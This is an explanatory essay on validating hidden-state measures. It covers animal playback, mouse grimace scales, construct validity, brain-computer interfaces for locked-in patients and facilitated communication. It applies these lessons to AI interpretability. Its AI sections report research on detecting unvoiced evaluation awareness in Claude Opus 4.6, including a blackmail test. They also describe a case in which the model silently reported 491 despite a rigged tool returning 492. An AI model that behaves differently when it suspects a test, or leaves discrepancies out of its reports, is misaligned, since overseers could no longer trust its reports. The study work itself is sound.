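The reward experiment is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment because its edit did not contain the answer. In the rhyme experiment, the edited description included "mouse", so the vector may simply have made the model more likely to write that word, whether or not it had planned a rhyme. In the reward experiment, the model had to combine the change to "penalty" with the formula and the user's request to arrive at an odd number, so the vector seems to have acted on something the model uses to choose a number.

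The edit may have erased the reward for even numbers rather than turned it into a penalty. Both would have the same result, because without the formula Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number as requested. The comparison with a random vector doesn't rule out erasure, since a random vector is unlikely to erase that particular reward. Asking for any number at all would separate the two explanations. The model would return to its usual mix of odd and even numbers if the edit had erased the reward, but would avoid even numbers if the edit had reversed it. The setup was also brittle.

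Successful steering also doesn't prove that the original description was true. Opus 4.6 was presumably not planning to write "mouse" before the edit, so the vector's success in making it do so shows only that the rebuilding model can find a direction that promotes "mouse". The evidence for the original description has to be that "rabbit" disappeared, but "mouse" might have simply replaced it. A useful control would use a vector built from two descriptions that never mentioned a rabbit, one about a hamster and one about a mouse. If that vector worked just as well, the word "rabbit" in the NLA's description would have contributed nothing to the result.

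### How interventions mislead

Animals respond to a loudspeaker for reasons unrelated to the message. New sounds attract attention, which then fades. In *Social familiarity strengthens neural and vocal responses to conspecific calls*, male zebra finches heard calls from a female cage-mate and from strangers over four days, and they answered less often each day. If the researchers had played the cage-mate's calls on the first day and the strangers' calls on the last, this decline would have looked like a preference for the cage-mate. They mixed the calls together, and the males answered their cage-mate more often and more quickly throughout.

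Tone is harder to control for. Many animals might flinch at any harsh, sudden noise, so a retreat from a supposed alarm call may be a response to its harshness rather than its meaning. Researchers can add another harsh call with a different supposed meaning, or check whether different calls produce different kinds of response, as they did in vervets.

Another common mistake is to reuse too few recordings. Suppose a biologist plays one alarm call and one contact call to 20 monkeys each, and the monkeys respond more to the alarm. The result may be due to something peculiar to that recording, such as a crackle or an unusually agitated caller. If responses vary by σ_r² from one recording to another and by σ_t² from one trial to another, then the average response to a type of call, based on k recordings and n trials, has a variance of

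σ_r²/k + σ_t²/n

If σ_r² and σ_t² both equal 1, one recording played 20 times gives a variance of 1.05. Playing it 100 times reduces the variance only to 1.01. With the same 20 trials, ten recordings played twice each give 0.15. Elie's 8,000 calls largely avoid this problem, as did an earlier Berkeley experiment, *Zebra finches identify individuals using vocal signatures unique to each call type*, which tested 13 finches on the calls of 45 others.

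An edit to a language model can change the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions this as a known source of illusions in *patching*, which replaces part of an activation with the matching part from another input. In a simplified example, two of the numbers in an activation are a and b. The number a is 1 for texts about rabbits and −1 for texts about mice, but no later layer uses it. The number b is always 0, but a later layer would react strongly if it changed.

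A researcher tests the direction in which a and b increase together. This direction distinguishes rabbits from mice because a differs between them. To turn a rabbit into a mouse along this direction, she has to lower both numbers equally, from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The later layer reacts to the new value of b, and the model writes "mouse". She concludes that she has found where the model represents the animal, but b never changes in normal use, so the model must be relying on something else.

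Steering carries the same risk, and a vector half as long as the activation is a large push. The broken couplets may mean that the push took the model outside its normal range. One check is whether a smaller push produces a smaller effect of the same kind. Another is whether the edited activation resembles any that the model produces without steering, for instance when it is planning to end a line with "mouse".

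Interventions can also miss a real cause. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) gave GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Munigety used a sparse autoencoder to find features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one of these features roughly halved the odds that the model gave to the right name over the wrong one, but those odds had averaged about 40 to 1, so the right name remained far more likely. Even with 15 of these features removed, the model got 98% of the sentences right.

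The features contributed, but a researcher who counted only right answers might have missed this, because the features accounted for just 31% of the variation in the activations and the model could draw on the rest. This is overdetermination, or something close to it. The features that responded most selectively to one name tended to have less effect when removed (correlation −0.56), so a feature with a very clear label may be a poor guide to what the model depends on.

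Playback can miss a call's meaning in a similar way. A monkey that hears an alarm while its neighbours go on eating calmly may trust the neighbours. Its failure to run shows only that the call was not enough in that situation, not that the call is meaningless.

### Whether playback is necessary

Paradise and colleagues, who proposed the ShufflEval test, argue that researchers can often do without playback, at least in the early stages of translating an animal's calls. Part of their case is about harm. They cite studies in which:

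- male sperm whales broke off feeding and resting dives and gathered together when they heard killer whales,
- toadfish called less and had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol after hearing dolphins,
- song sparrows produced about 40% fewer young when they were exposed to predator sounds over a long period, and
- marmosets that heard friendly calls every day temporarily became friendlier.

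The first three involve predator sounds, so they are weaker evidence of the harm from playing a contact call a few times. The marmoset result is also a scientific problem, because a playback that creates a behaviour can mislead anyone studying natural behaviour. Some effects may last for years or even a lifetime, although the study that Paradise and colleagues cite for this used playback to trap birds, and the birds may have remembered being trapped rather than the playback.

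The other part of the case is the bound on how much researchers lose by only recording, which follows from a short calculation. If each of n experiments perfectly answers b yes-or-no questions, together they identify the best of 2^(bn) candidate translators. When a recording costs a fraction ε of an experiment, researchers with 1/c of the budget can instead afford

m = n / (εc)

recordings, and they pick the candidate with the lowest average loss on these. A standard result in learning theory states that, with 99% probability, the true loss of their choice is no more than √(2 ln(100N)/m) above that of the best of N candidates. Putting in N = 2^(bn) and rounding up gives

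extra loss ≤ √(εc × (3b/2 + 10/n))

With b at 1, c at 4 and ε at 1/2400, the researchers get 600 recordings for each experiment they forgo, which gives the team's limit of about 0.05 for large n. This result depends heavily on the cost ratio. If an experiment cost only 100 times as much as a recording, the limit would be 0.24, and at ten times as much it would be 0.77, which guarantees very little. Paradise and colleagues let "cost" include the ethical burden of disturbing animals, so people who disagree about how bad it is to frighten a whale will also disagree about ε.

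They concede that experiments may be especially useful in four cases. Searching through 2^(bn) candidates could take an impossible amount of computing, which an experiment might reduce. Two calls may differ so finely that recordings seldom reveal the difference. The animals may have messages for situations that nobody has recorded. Recordings may not show what the animals would have done if the call had been different or absent. They add that experiments could become worthwhile once translators are more than about 90% accurate.

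The last of the four exceptions covers much of what biologists want to know. Claiming that whales use a coda to coordinate dives implies that they would have behaved differently without it. More recordings can rule out some rival explanations, for instance by comparing only whales that seem equally hungry, but they can't rule out causes that nobody thought to measure. Playing the coda at random times accounts for measured and unmeasured causes at once. The bound doesn't reflect this advantage because it uses the same loss, calculated from observations, for both groups of researchers. Two translators that fit the observations equally well have the same loss even if only one is right.

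This makes playback most useful late in the process, when recordings have narrowed the candidates to a few. Biologists would then need to play only the calls for which those candidates predict different responses, and could choose contact calls over alarms where either would settle the question. For captive animals, another option is a task like Elie's, in which finches worked for seeds and could skip any call they didn't want to hear.

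## Changing the subject's situation and comparing independent methods

Playback and steering supply a signal and measure what the subject does next. Researchers can instead change the subject's situation in a way that should alter its inner state, then check whether the readings change as expected. A score that measures pain should rise after surgery and fall after a painkiller. It should also agree with other signs of pain, and it shouldn't rise just because the animal is frightened. Psychologists set out this kind of test in the 1950s for measures of things like anxiety, which nobody could observe directly.

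### An anxiety test with no answer key

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a supposed attribute of people that affects their test results. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure of something unobservable behaves as theory predicts that thing should. Psychologists need it whenever they have no observable standard they fully accept.

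Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough to use the test to predict sweating, but anyone who says it measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. In their example, the scores also correlate with other students' ratings of tenseness (0.45), with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking (0.55) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68). They barely correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

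Cronbach and Meehl call such a web of predictions a *nomological network*. The predictions must be definite enough to fail, because a researcher with a vague theory can explain away any result. Even when the predictions succeed, the construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

A measure can also match an independent criterion too closely. Churchgoers should score higher on average than other people on a scale of attitudes to the church. But some people attend reluctantly and others approve of the church without attending, so a scale that separated the two groups perfectly would probably be measuring attendance rather than attitudes.

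Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, add that a measure should agree with very different measures of the same thing (*convergent* validity) and disagree with measures of other things (*discriminant* validity). In one of their examples, a 1937 study of animals' drives, researchers used an activity wheel to measure both hunger and thirst. The two scores correlated at 0.87, about as high as repeated measurements of either drive alone. Yet hunger measured on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus. The wheel scores evidently depended heavily on how the animals behaved in wheels.

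Many psychologists still skip these checks. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Grimacing mice

Animal pain researchers have done more of this work than most. *How facial expressions reveal acute pain in domestic animals* credits Langford's team with developing the 2010 mouse grimace scale. People score photographs of a mouse's face from 0 to 2 on five features: narrowed eyes, bulging nose, bulging cheeks, ear position, and whisker position.

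Researchers photographed mice before and after an injection that causes abdominal cramps, and cropped the pictures to hide the body. Seven trained scorers, who didn't know which pictures were which, sorted them correctly 72% of the time on average. With high-definition video this rose to over 97%. But these figures show only that the injection changes the face, and it might do so by making the mouse frightened or ill.

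Changing the dose gave better evidence. Mice given more of a drug that inflames the bladder grimaced more strongly, and morphine reduced the grimace, with a larger effect at the higher morphine dose. Morphine did not change the faces of mice that had not received the bladder drug. *The Rat Grimace Scale* (Sotocinal, Sorge and colleagues, 2011) found a similar effect of morphine dose in rats. The mouse team also tested pain that no experimenter had directly inflicted. Mice with a mutation that causes migraine in people grimaced more than normal mice when restrained, and a migraine drug prevented this.

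The team tried 14 painful procedures. Pain lasting between ten minutes and a few hours usually produced a grimace, but very brief pain usually did not, and neither did nerve injuries that should hurt for weeks. The researchers suggested that mice might suppress their expressions when pain is brief, or that nerve pain might come in bursts that the camera missed. Both explanations are plausible, but enough explanations like these could reconcile the scale with almost any result. A low score doesn't show that a mouse is free of pain. *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents*, a recent review, notes that facial changes often disappear within about 48 hours, which limits their use in assessing chronic pain.

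A raised score doesn't prove pain either. Restraint raised the scores before any painful procedure, and sleeping, grooming and sick mice show some of the same features. Miller and Leach (2015) point out in *The Mouse Grimace Scale* that people often wrongly assume a mouse without pain will score zero.

Damage to the rostral anterior insula, a region active in people during pain with a strong emotional component, reduced the grimace but not the cramps, which hints that the grimace reflects how unpleasant the pain is. However, only four mice had damage in the right place, and damage to two other areas linked to the unpleasantness of pain had no effect.

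### Automating the grimace scale

*GrimACE* (Sturman, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) automated the scoring with a neural network trained on 1,245 pictures scored by one expert. On mice absent from the training data, the network's scores correlated with the expert's at 0.87, so it had learned to score as the expert does. Two trainees taught by the expert gave remarkably different scores for the same pictures, and the researchers think they could have trained the network to imitate any of the three.

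The evidence about pain comes from how the scores changed. The mice's scores rose four hours after brain surgery, then fell over the next two or three days. A routine inspection at four hours found nothing wrong with any of the mice. Eight mice that had no surgery kept low scores throughout.

Surgery also changes how a mouse looks, so the network could in principle be responding to stitches or to the implant on the mouse's head. Sturman and colleagues suspect that the operation itself may also have moved the ears. The implant can't explain the whole pattern, because it stayed in place while the scores fell. The scores also didn't simply reflect how active the mice were. In the second of two experiments, mice given an opioid and an anti-inflammatory drug moved much more at four hours than mice given only the anti-inflammatory, but their grimace scores were no different.

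For ethical reasons, no group in the study had surgery without painkillers, so the study couldn't test whether the automated score falls when a painkiller works. It also lacked a group that received only the anaesthetic.

*Machine Learning-Guided Video Analysis Identifies Sound-Evoked Pain-Related Behaviors* counted mice as showing pain-related behaviour only if their facial scores and body-position scores both changed. An injection of CGRP, a molecule involved in migraine, changed both scores, and salt water changed neither. Requiring both changes is stricter than using the face alone, although an unpleasant state other than pain might also affect both scores.

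### Testing whether Claude suspects a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the same approach to the problem raised by the blackmail transcript. Developers want safety tests to show how a model would behave in real use, so they need to know when it suspects a test but doesn't say so. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, but if an NLA detects it, the NLA's descriptions should mention tests more often when Claude Opus 4.6 has better reason to suspect one.

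The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and ran the NLA on the activation at each one. An automated grader then judged whether each description showed awareness of a test. If at least one of the 50 did, the transcript counted as "aware". Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. A separate grader looked for suspicion in the model's own words.

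They then varied the situation in three ways.

The researchers compared 16 evaluations with real conversations. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and they treated that rate as an approximate noise floor. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never voiced any suspicion.

Researchers built a steering vector from the difference between a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a matching prompt that did not. Adding the vector increased the share of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations, and subtracting it reduced the share. This held even on two sets of exam-style questions where the model never mentioned a test.

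Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect suspicion the model doesn't voice. The direction of the results supports this, but the noise floor of two out of 50 is a rough estimate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with 6% of its transcripts flagged may be no different from ordinary coding, though one with 60% flagged clearly differs.

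The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description has a probability p of triggering the grader, independently of the others, the chance of flagging a transcript is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

A rate of 4% corresponds to a p of about 0.08%. With 500 tokens instead of 50, the same p would flag a third of the transcripts. The researchers call their rule arbitrary and warn that a score of 20% does not mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

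### Where the model said more than the NLA

The blackmail evaluation was the only one in which the model's output expressed suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. It should have been an easy case for the NLA, but the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the output expressed suspicion.

Sampling could explain part of the shortfall. If the model spends 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response discussing whether the situation is a test, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss that passage entirely about 60% of the time. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't express it, and more sampling wouldn't fix that.

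Cronbach and Meehl note that when two measures of the same construct disagree, the fault may lie in either measure or in the idea of the construct. Here the NLA may have missed a real suspicion, perhaps because it reads only one layer. Or the model may have written about being tested without holding anything like a lasting belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues favor the first explanation, that the NLA apparently underestimated the model's awareness. That is reasonable, but it means a low NLA score doesn't show that a model believes its situation is real.

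### Suspicion, or the look of a test

All three manipulations changed more than the model's reasons for suspicion. Evaluations look different from real conversations, and the rewritten prompts removed features such as lettered answer options. An NLA that responded only to the style of a test would have produced the same pattern.

Some of the flagged descriptions fit this explanation. One was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to a well-known set of hard science questions. A tutor can recognise an exam question without believing that she is sitting the exam. The two flagged coding transcripts are even clearer examples. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method had picked up the topic of testing even though neither conversation was a test.

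The suspicion could also come from the describing model's prior rather than the activation, and more realistic prompts would reduce it in either case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA could draw conclusions that aren't in the activation, but think this is less likely when it receives one activation rather than the whole text.

The steering experiment has a different weakness. The researchers added a vector associated with testing to the same activations that the NLA then described, so an increase in mentions of tests shows that the NLA can detect a planted signal, as in a known-answer trial. Subtracting the vector is more informative because it reduced mentions that had appeared without steering. This suggests that the NLA had been responding to something similar to the difference between the two prompts. That difference could still be the topic of testing rather than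 a belief about the current conversation.

One of the controls weakens the simplest version of the style explanation. The researchers included real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful requests or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. These can look a lot like safety tests, yet the method flagged few of them. A fuller experiment would separate the look of a test from the reasons to believe in one:

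| Situation | If the NLA tracks suspicion | If it tracks the look of a test |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious test | High | High |
| An ordinary request | Low | Low |
| A student wants help with an old exam paper | Low | High |
| An ordinary-looking request, after the model has learned that such requests are tests | High | Low |

The three manipulations mostly compare the first two rows, where both explanations predict the same result. Comparing the last two rows would distinguish the explanations, though some overlap would be normal because a model may mistake the exam paper for a test of itself. As with the churchgoers, an NLA that flagged every evaluation and no real conversation would probably be detecting the evaluations themselves, since a model should sometimes mistake one for the other.

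### When several methods agree

Researchers often support an NLA's description with evidence from another interpretability method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong general agreement between the descriptions and the features of sparse autoencoders. They add that this agreement is hard to measure because the descriptions are usually more specific than the features. For example, a feature for Korean history can support the claim that a text is about Korea, but not that it mentions a particular king.

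In another case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. The researchers checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. In the graph, a feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the problem, and this early answer influenced the output more than the tool's result did.

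The graph supports the NLA's account of where the answer came from. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph, as they describe it, doesn't test that interpretation.

Agreement between methods on a feature also doesn't show that the model uses it. Munigety removed name features from GPT-2 and tested the effect with reworded prompts. The features could still respond to the right names even when removing them had much less effect than it did with the original prompts. An NLA and an SAE could therefore both correctly identify a name in an activation when the model barely relies on that feature.

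Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that Claude suspects a test, and that each of several methods reports suspicion 80% of the time when it is present and 20% of the time when it is absent. One positive report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises the probability to 50%. Three positive reports multiply the odds by 4³, or 64, and raise the probability to 94% if the methods err independently, but if they always err together, the probability stays at 50%.

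Now suppose half of those false reports have a common cause. In 10% of the cases without suspicion, the text looks so much like a test that every method gets it wrong. In the remaining cases, each method errs separately 11% of the time, so its overall error rate is still 20%. The chance that all three are wrong together is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.101

The chance that all three correctly report a real suspicion is 0.8³, or 0.512. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds by only about 5:

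| Methods reporting suspicion | Probability that it is real |
|---|---|
| One | 50% |
| Three with a shared weakness | 56% |
| Any number with the same shared weakness | At most 71% |
| Two that err independently | 80% |
| Three that err independently | 94% |

Two unrelated methods are worth more than any number that share this weakness.

Interpretability methods can share a source of error in many ways. NLAs and SAEs both work from activations. An attribution graph is built from SAE features, so it inherits any gaps in them. In the evaluation-awareness study, Claude wrote the summaries the NLA first learned from, provided the starting point for the describing model, and rewrote the prompts to look realistic. If Claude is wrong about what gives a test away, the error could affect both the manipulation and the measurement.

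Methods can also miss the same thing. Denamganaï gave two open models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran each question again without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint. Activation oracles and a method that lists the words an activation most strongly promotes also revealed little about it. An auditor who relied on these three methods might have taken their agreement as evidence that the hint had no effect.

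Evidence from outside the activations is more likely to be independent. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before it appeared and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, then searched the training data and found such examples.

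A made-up NLA explanation about Russian users would have been unlikely to lead researchers to a real fault in the data. But that fault, which explains why the model switched languages, could have caused the switch without the model forming any belief about who the user was.

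## Answers from the subject itself

A mouse cannot tell us how much its surgery hurt. Some people are nearly as hard to question because injury or disease has left them unable to speak or move. Researchers have given a few of them a way to answer through brain activity. These answers could confirm or correct a decoder's readings, but only if they come from the patient and she is right about her own mind.

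### Imagining tennis

*Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006) describes a 23-year-old woman who had shown no sign of awareness in the five months since a road accident. Adrian Owen's team put her in an fMRI scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis at some times and walking through her home at others. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates an area involved in planning movement, and imagining the walk activates areas involved in finding one's way. The woman's scans showed the same two patterns.

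One objection was that words like "tennis" might trigger this activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) answered in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* that additional data ruled this out. The neurologist Lionel Naccache, quoted in *The Psychologist*, had a different doubt, asking why the woman never moved on purpose if she was conscious and her motor pathways were undamaged.

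Questions are a harder test than commands. In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010), Martin Monti's team scanned 54 patients and found five who could produce the two patterns on request. They then asked one of the five about his family, such as whether his father's name was Alexander, and had him imagine tennis for yes and the house for no. His scans matched the correct answer for five of the six questions and were unclear for the other. Guessing would get five out of five right about 3% of the time. An automatic reaction to the word "Alexander" can't explain the result, because the question doesn't indicate which scene to imagine.

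### Positive results from patients who heard no commands

Few hospitals can scan such patients repeatedly, so Damian Cruse's team tried EEG at the bedside. In *Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state* (2011), they asked 16 patients to imagine moving a hand or their toes, and reported that a classifier could distinguish the two imagined movements in three patients. *A Feasibility Study of an Improved Procedure for Using EEG* gives the classifier's accuracy as 61–78%.

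In their *Reanalysis* of Cruse's data, Goldfine, Schiff and colleagues (2013) objected to the statistics. They explain in their *Webappendix* that the trials came in blocks of "hand" or "toe". Cruse's test treated every trial as separate evidence, but EEG drifts, so neighbouring trials tend to look alike whatever the patient is doing. Suppose (with invented figures) that a classifier gets 60 trials right out of 90. If the trials are independent, guessing does at least that well about once in 1,000 attempts. If they come in six blocks of 15, and all the trials in a block go the same way, the result amounts to four blocks right out of six, and guessing does at least that well 34% of the time. A reviewer of the reanalysis agreed that the criticism was correct.

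Thirteen years later, it turned out that an earlier test from Goldfine's own group had a similar fault. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, ran a null test on ten published EEG methods. They took recordings of patients to whom nobody had given any command, pretended that commands had come at the usual times, and counted how many patients each method called positive. Seven methods did so for 0% to 6.9% of the first group. The other three, by Goldfine's, du Bois's and Guger's teams, did much worse:

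| Method | First group | New patients | In a coma after cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfine 2011 | 23.3% | 22.9% | 11.5% |
| du Bois 2026 | 22.2% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
| Guger 2018 | 13.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

Goldfine's test treated overlapping estimates from the EEG after a single command as if they were independent. When Gorenshtein and colleagues counted each command as one piece of evidence, false positives fell to 0.8% in new patients. The corrected test still detected 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movements and resting. But it could tell left-hand from right-hand imagery in only 4.3% of another group of patients. A positive result therefore suggests that the patient did something in response to the command, but provides little evidence of whether she imagined what the researchers asked.

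Repeating a test makes a false positive more likely if one success is enough. With Guger's threshold, the share of patients called positive rose from 14% after one run to 63% after seven.

These figures come from reconstructions of the methods, and some depend heavily on details that the original papers left out. A second reconstruction of du Bois's method classified 96% of one set of recordings as positive, while the first classified 26.5% as positive. The method is also only a criterion for admitting patients to training. When Gorenshtein and colleagues added the permutation test that du Bois's team reports separately, the method's positive rate in the first group fell to 2.3%.

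Cruse's method did fairly well on the null test, with a false-positive rate of about 2% in new patients, though its own rule implies 0.5%. This doesn't fully answer Goldfine's objection. The test covers slow drift in the EEG, but patients in the real experiment also heard different instructions for "hand" and "toe" blocks, and nobody in these recordings heard either.

### One patient in four

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study, pooled 353 patients from six centres in Europe and North America. Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on fMRI or EEG. Of the 112 who did respond at the bedside, only 43 (38%) also did so on these tests. The tests therefore miss most patients known to follow commands, perhaps because sustaining a mental task for minutes is harder than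 squeezing a hand once.

One could use the second figure to correct the first. Let x be the share of unresponsive patients who can follow commands, and f the rate of false positives among those who can't. If the hidden followers pass as often as the visible ones, then

0.384x + f(1 − x) = 0.249

x is 65% if there are no false positives, 52% if f is 10%, and 27% if f is 20%. Bodien and colleagues regard a positive result as specific because the centres chose strict methods and corrected for multiple comparisons. But some of the centres compared EEG power spectra, which is broadly what Goldfine's test does, and a patient who had both fMRI and EEG needed to pass only one. Running Gorenshtein's null test on each centre's complete procedure would be worthwhile.

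The two kinds of scan also hardly agreed about which patients had responded, with agreement between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two good measures of the same ability should agree more closely, although awareness fluctuates in these patients and the tasks were not identical. The share of unresponsive patients who passed ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, partly because the centres recruited different patients and used different methods.

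### A retraction, then an implant

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Patients can often communicate with their eyes until late in the disease, and those who lose even this ability are *completely locked in*. Niels Birbaumer of the University of Tübingen had suggested that these patients can no longer will anything, because their deliberate efforts no longer have any effect. His team therefore asked patients only to think "yes" or "no", which should take little effort.

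Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues (2017), in *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State*, reported communicating with four patients. Light sensors on the scalp measured changes in blood oxygen while the patients heard statements such as "Berlin is the capital of France" or "Your husband's name is Joachim". The team said a classifier got more than 70% of the answers right, and went on to ask questions whose answers nobody else knew.

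Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the same university, reanalysed the data in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019). He found that the team had averaged each sensor channel's signal over all trials and sessions, then compared "yes" with "no" across the 20 channels. But neighbouring channels pick up nearly the same signal, so this is like reading 20 thermometers in one room on a Monday and a Tuesday. Each day's readings would be so similar that almost any difference between the two days would look significant, but it would not show whether Tuesdays are generally warmer.

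Spüler then shuffled the "yes" and "no" labels at random ten times, and the team's method found a significant difference every time. When he kept the variation between sessions, the difference disappeared for all four patients. His own classifier was right 49.4% of the time. He could not explain the accuracy of over 70% that the team reported for live sessions, because the paper didn't give enough detail.

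Germany's main research funder, the DFG, then investigated. Its *Scientific Misconduct* (2019) reports that the researchers had not filmed every session, though they had claimed to, had analysed individual patients' data only in summary form, and had left out much of the data without making this clear. The DFG imposed sanctions on Birbaumer and Chaudhary but did not rule on whether completely locked-in patients can communicate. The journal's editors warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2019) that the data and conclusions might be unreliable, and the journal published its *Retraction* (2019) that December. Birbaumer told Scientific American that he stood by the work. He also sued, and the case was settled. According to DFG (2022), both sides accepted that the investigation had followed proper procedure, the sanctions would end in January 2023, and the court made no finding of its own about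 the misconduct.

The retraction removed one claim that such patients could answer questions, but it did not settle whether they can. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* (2018) had separately reported that a completely locked-in patient could answer yes/no questions using flickering lights and EEG.

Birbaumer's group published a much stronger case in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022). The patient was a man with ALS who had two 64-electrode grids implanted in his motor cortex. For almost three months, neither trying to answer questions with his old eye movements nor imagining hand movements produced a usable signal. The team then played him a tone whose pitch followed the firing rate of some of his neurons, and he learned to raise or lower it. A high tone meant yes and a low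 one no, and he used them to pick letters that a computer read aloud.

Several checks support the man's answers. Before each spelling session, he had to match a series of high and low target tones, and he got 4,936 out of 5,700 right (86.6%). On his first three days with the speller, the team asked him to copy his name, his wife's and his son's, and he did so correctly. If the speller's 30 options were equally likely, a five-letter name would come up by chance once in about 24 million attempts. The team also asked him questions he should have known the answers to.

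He produced intelligible text on 44 of the 107 days he tried, at about one letter a minute. He asked for a beer, and for his head to be raised when visitors came. Three of the paper's authors judged which text was intelligible, and the readers had to fill some gaps, as when they took "kop?f immerlqz gerad" to mean "head always straight". Nick Ramsey, an outside expert paid by the institute in charge to audit the study, told The Hospitalist (2022) that the data were valid but the results were "not stunningly good".

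On 63 days the man's attempts produced nothing intelligible, as one would expect from a device that depends on an unreliable signal. These failures are reassuring because a decoder with a powerful language model might have produced a grammatical request on every one of those days.

### Whose hand is typing

Facilitated communication shows that sincere people can be completely wrong about where an answer comes from. A helper, called the facilitator, supports the hand or arm of someone who can't speak, often because of autism, while that person types. The method spread through American schools and clinics in the early 1990s. People who had never used language seemed to write fluent sentences and even poetry, which delighted their families.

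Douglas Wheeler's team tested it in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993), with 12 people with autism who were among the best typists in their programme, and nine facilitators. The participants had to name pictures of everyday objects. In some trials the facilitator saw no picture. In others both people saw one, but neither could see the other's, and the two pictures were sometimes different. Take a participant who is looking at a key:

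| Facilitator sees | Typed if the participant is answering | Typed if the facilitator is |
|---|---|---|
| A key | Key | Key |
| A cup | Key | Cup |
| Nothing | Key | A guess |

Participants typed the name of the picture they were shown only when the facilitator had seen the same one. When the pictures differed, they sometimes typed the name of the facilitator's picture instead. The facilitators had been guiding the participants' hands without knowing it, so the messages were confabulations, much like those of a decoder.

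Supporters objected that a test might make participants anxious or uncooperative. That could explain a blank or a wrong letter, but not why an anxious person would type "cup" when only the facilitator had seen a picture of one. Showing two pictures is better than hiding one because the two explanations then predict different words.

### A language model in the facilitator's chair

A decoder with a strong language model has a built-in facilitator. Suppose a nurse asks a paralysed patient, "Would you like more pain relief?" The patient tries to say no, and the signal favours "no" by 3 to 1. The language model has received the question too, and from experience of such conversations it favours "yes" by 9 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 9 to 3, so the decoder will probably output "yes". If the patient had tried to say yes, the odds would have been 27 to 1. The decoder says yes either way,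 and everyone in the room finds the answer sensible. (All the figures are invented.)

Wheeler's design applies directly here. The patient hears one question while the language model receives another that most people would answer with no, such as "Shall I switch off your music?" If the decoder's output changes to "no" whatever the patient tries to say, the answers have been coming from the language model. If the output follows what the patient tries to say, the patient's signal is determining it. The same test works for full sentences, where the evidence would be even plainer. If the patient hears a question about her daughter while the language model receives the lunch menu, a reply about soup would show that the model is supplying the content.

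Researchers sometimes give the interpreter the answer by accident. The EEG-to-text studies that Jo's team criticised used teacher forcing during testing, which gave the language model the correct previous words, rather as if Wheeler had shown every facilitator the participant's picture.

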